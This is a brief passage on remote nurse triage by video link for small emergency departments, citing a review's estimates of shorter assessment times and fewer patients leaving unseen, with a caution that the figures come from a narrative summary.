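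One experienced nurse on a video link could also take the second looks for several small departments, provided someone on site can measure vital signs. The research that Ashour and El-Banna reviewed suggests that remote triage shortened the time to a clinical assessment by 15 to 40 percent and lowered the share of patients who left without seeing anyone by 2 to 8 percentage points. These figures come from a narrative summary of varied studies, so a particular hospital might gain less.
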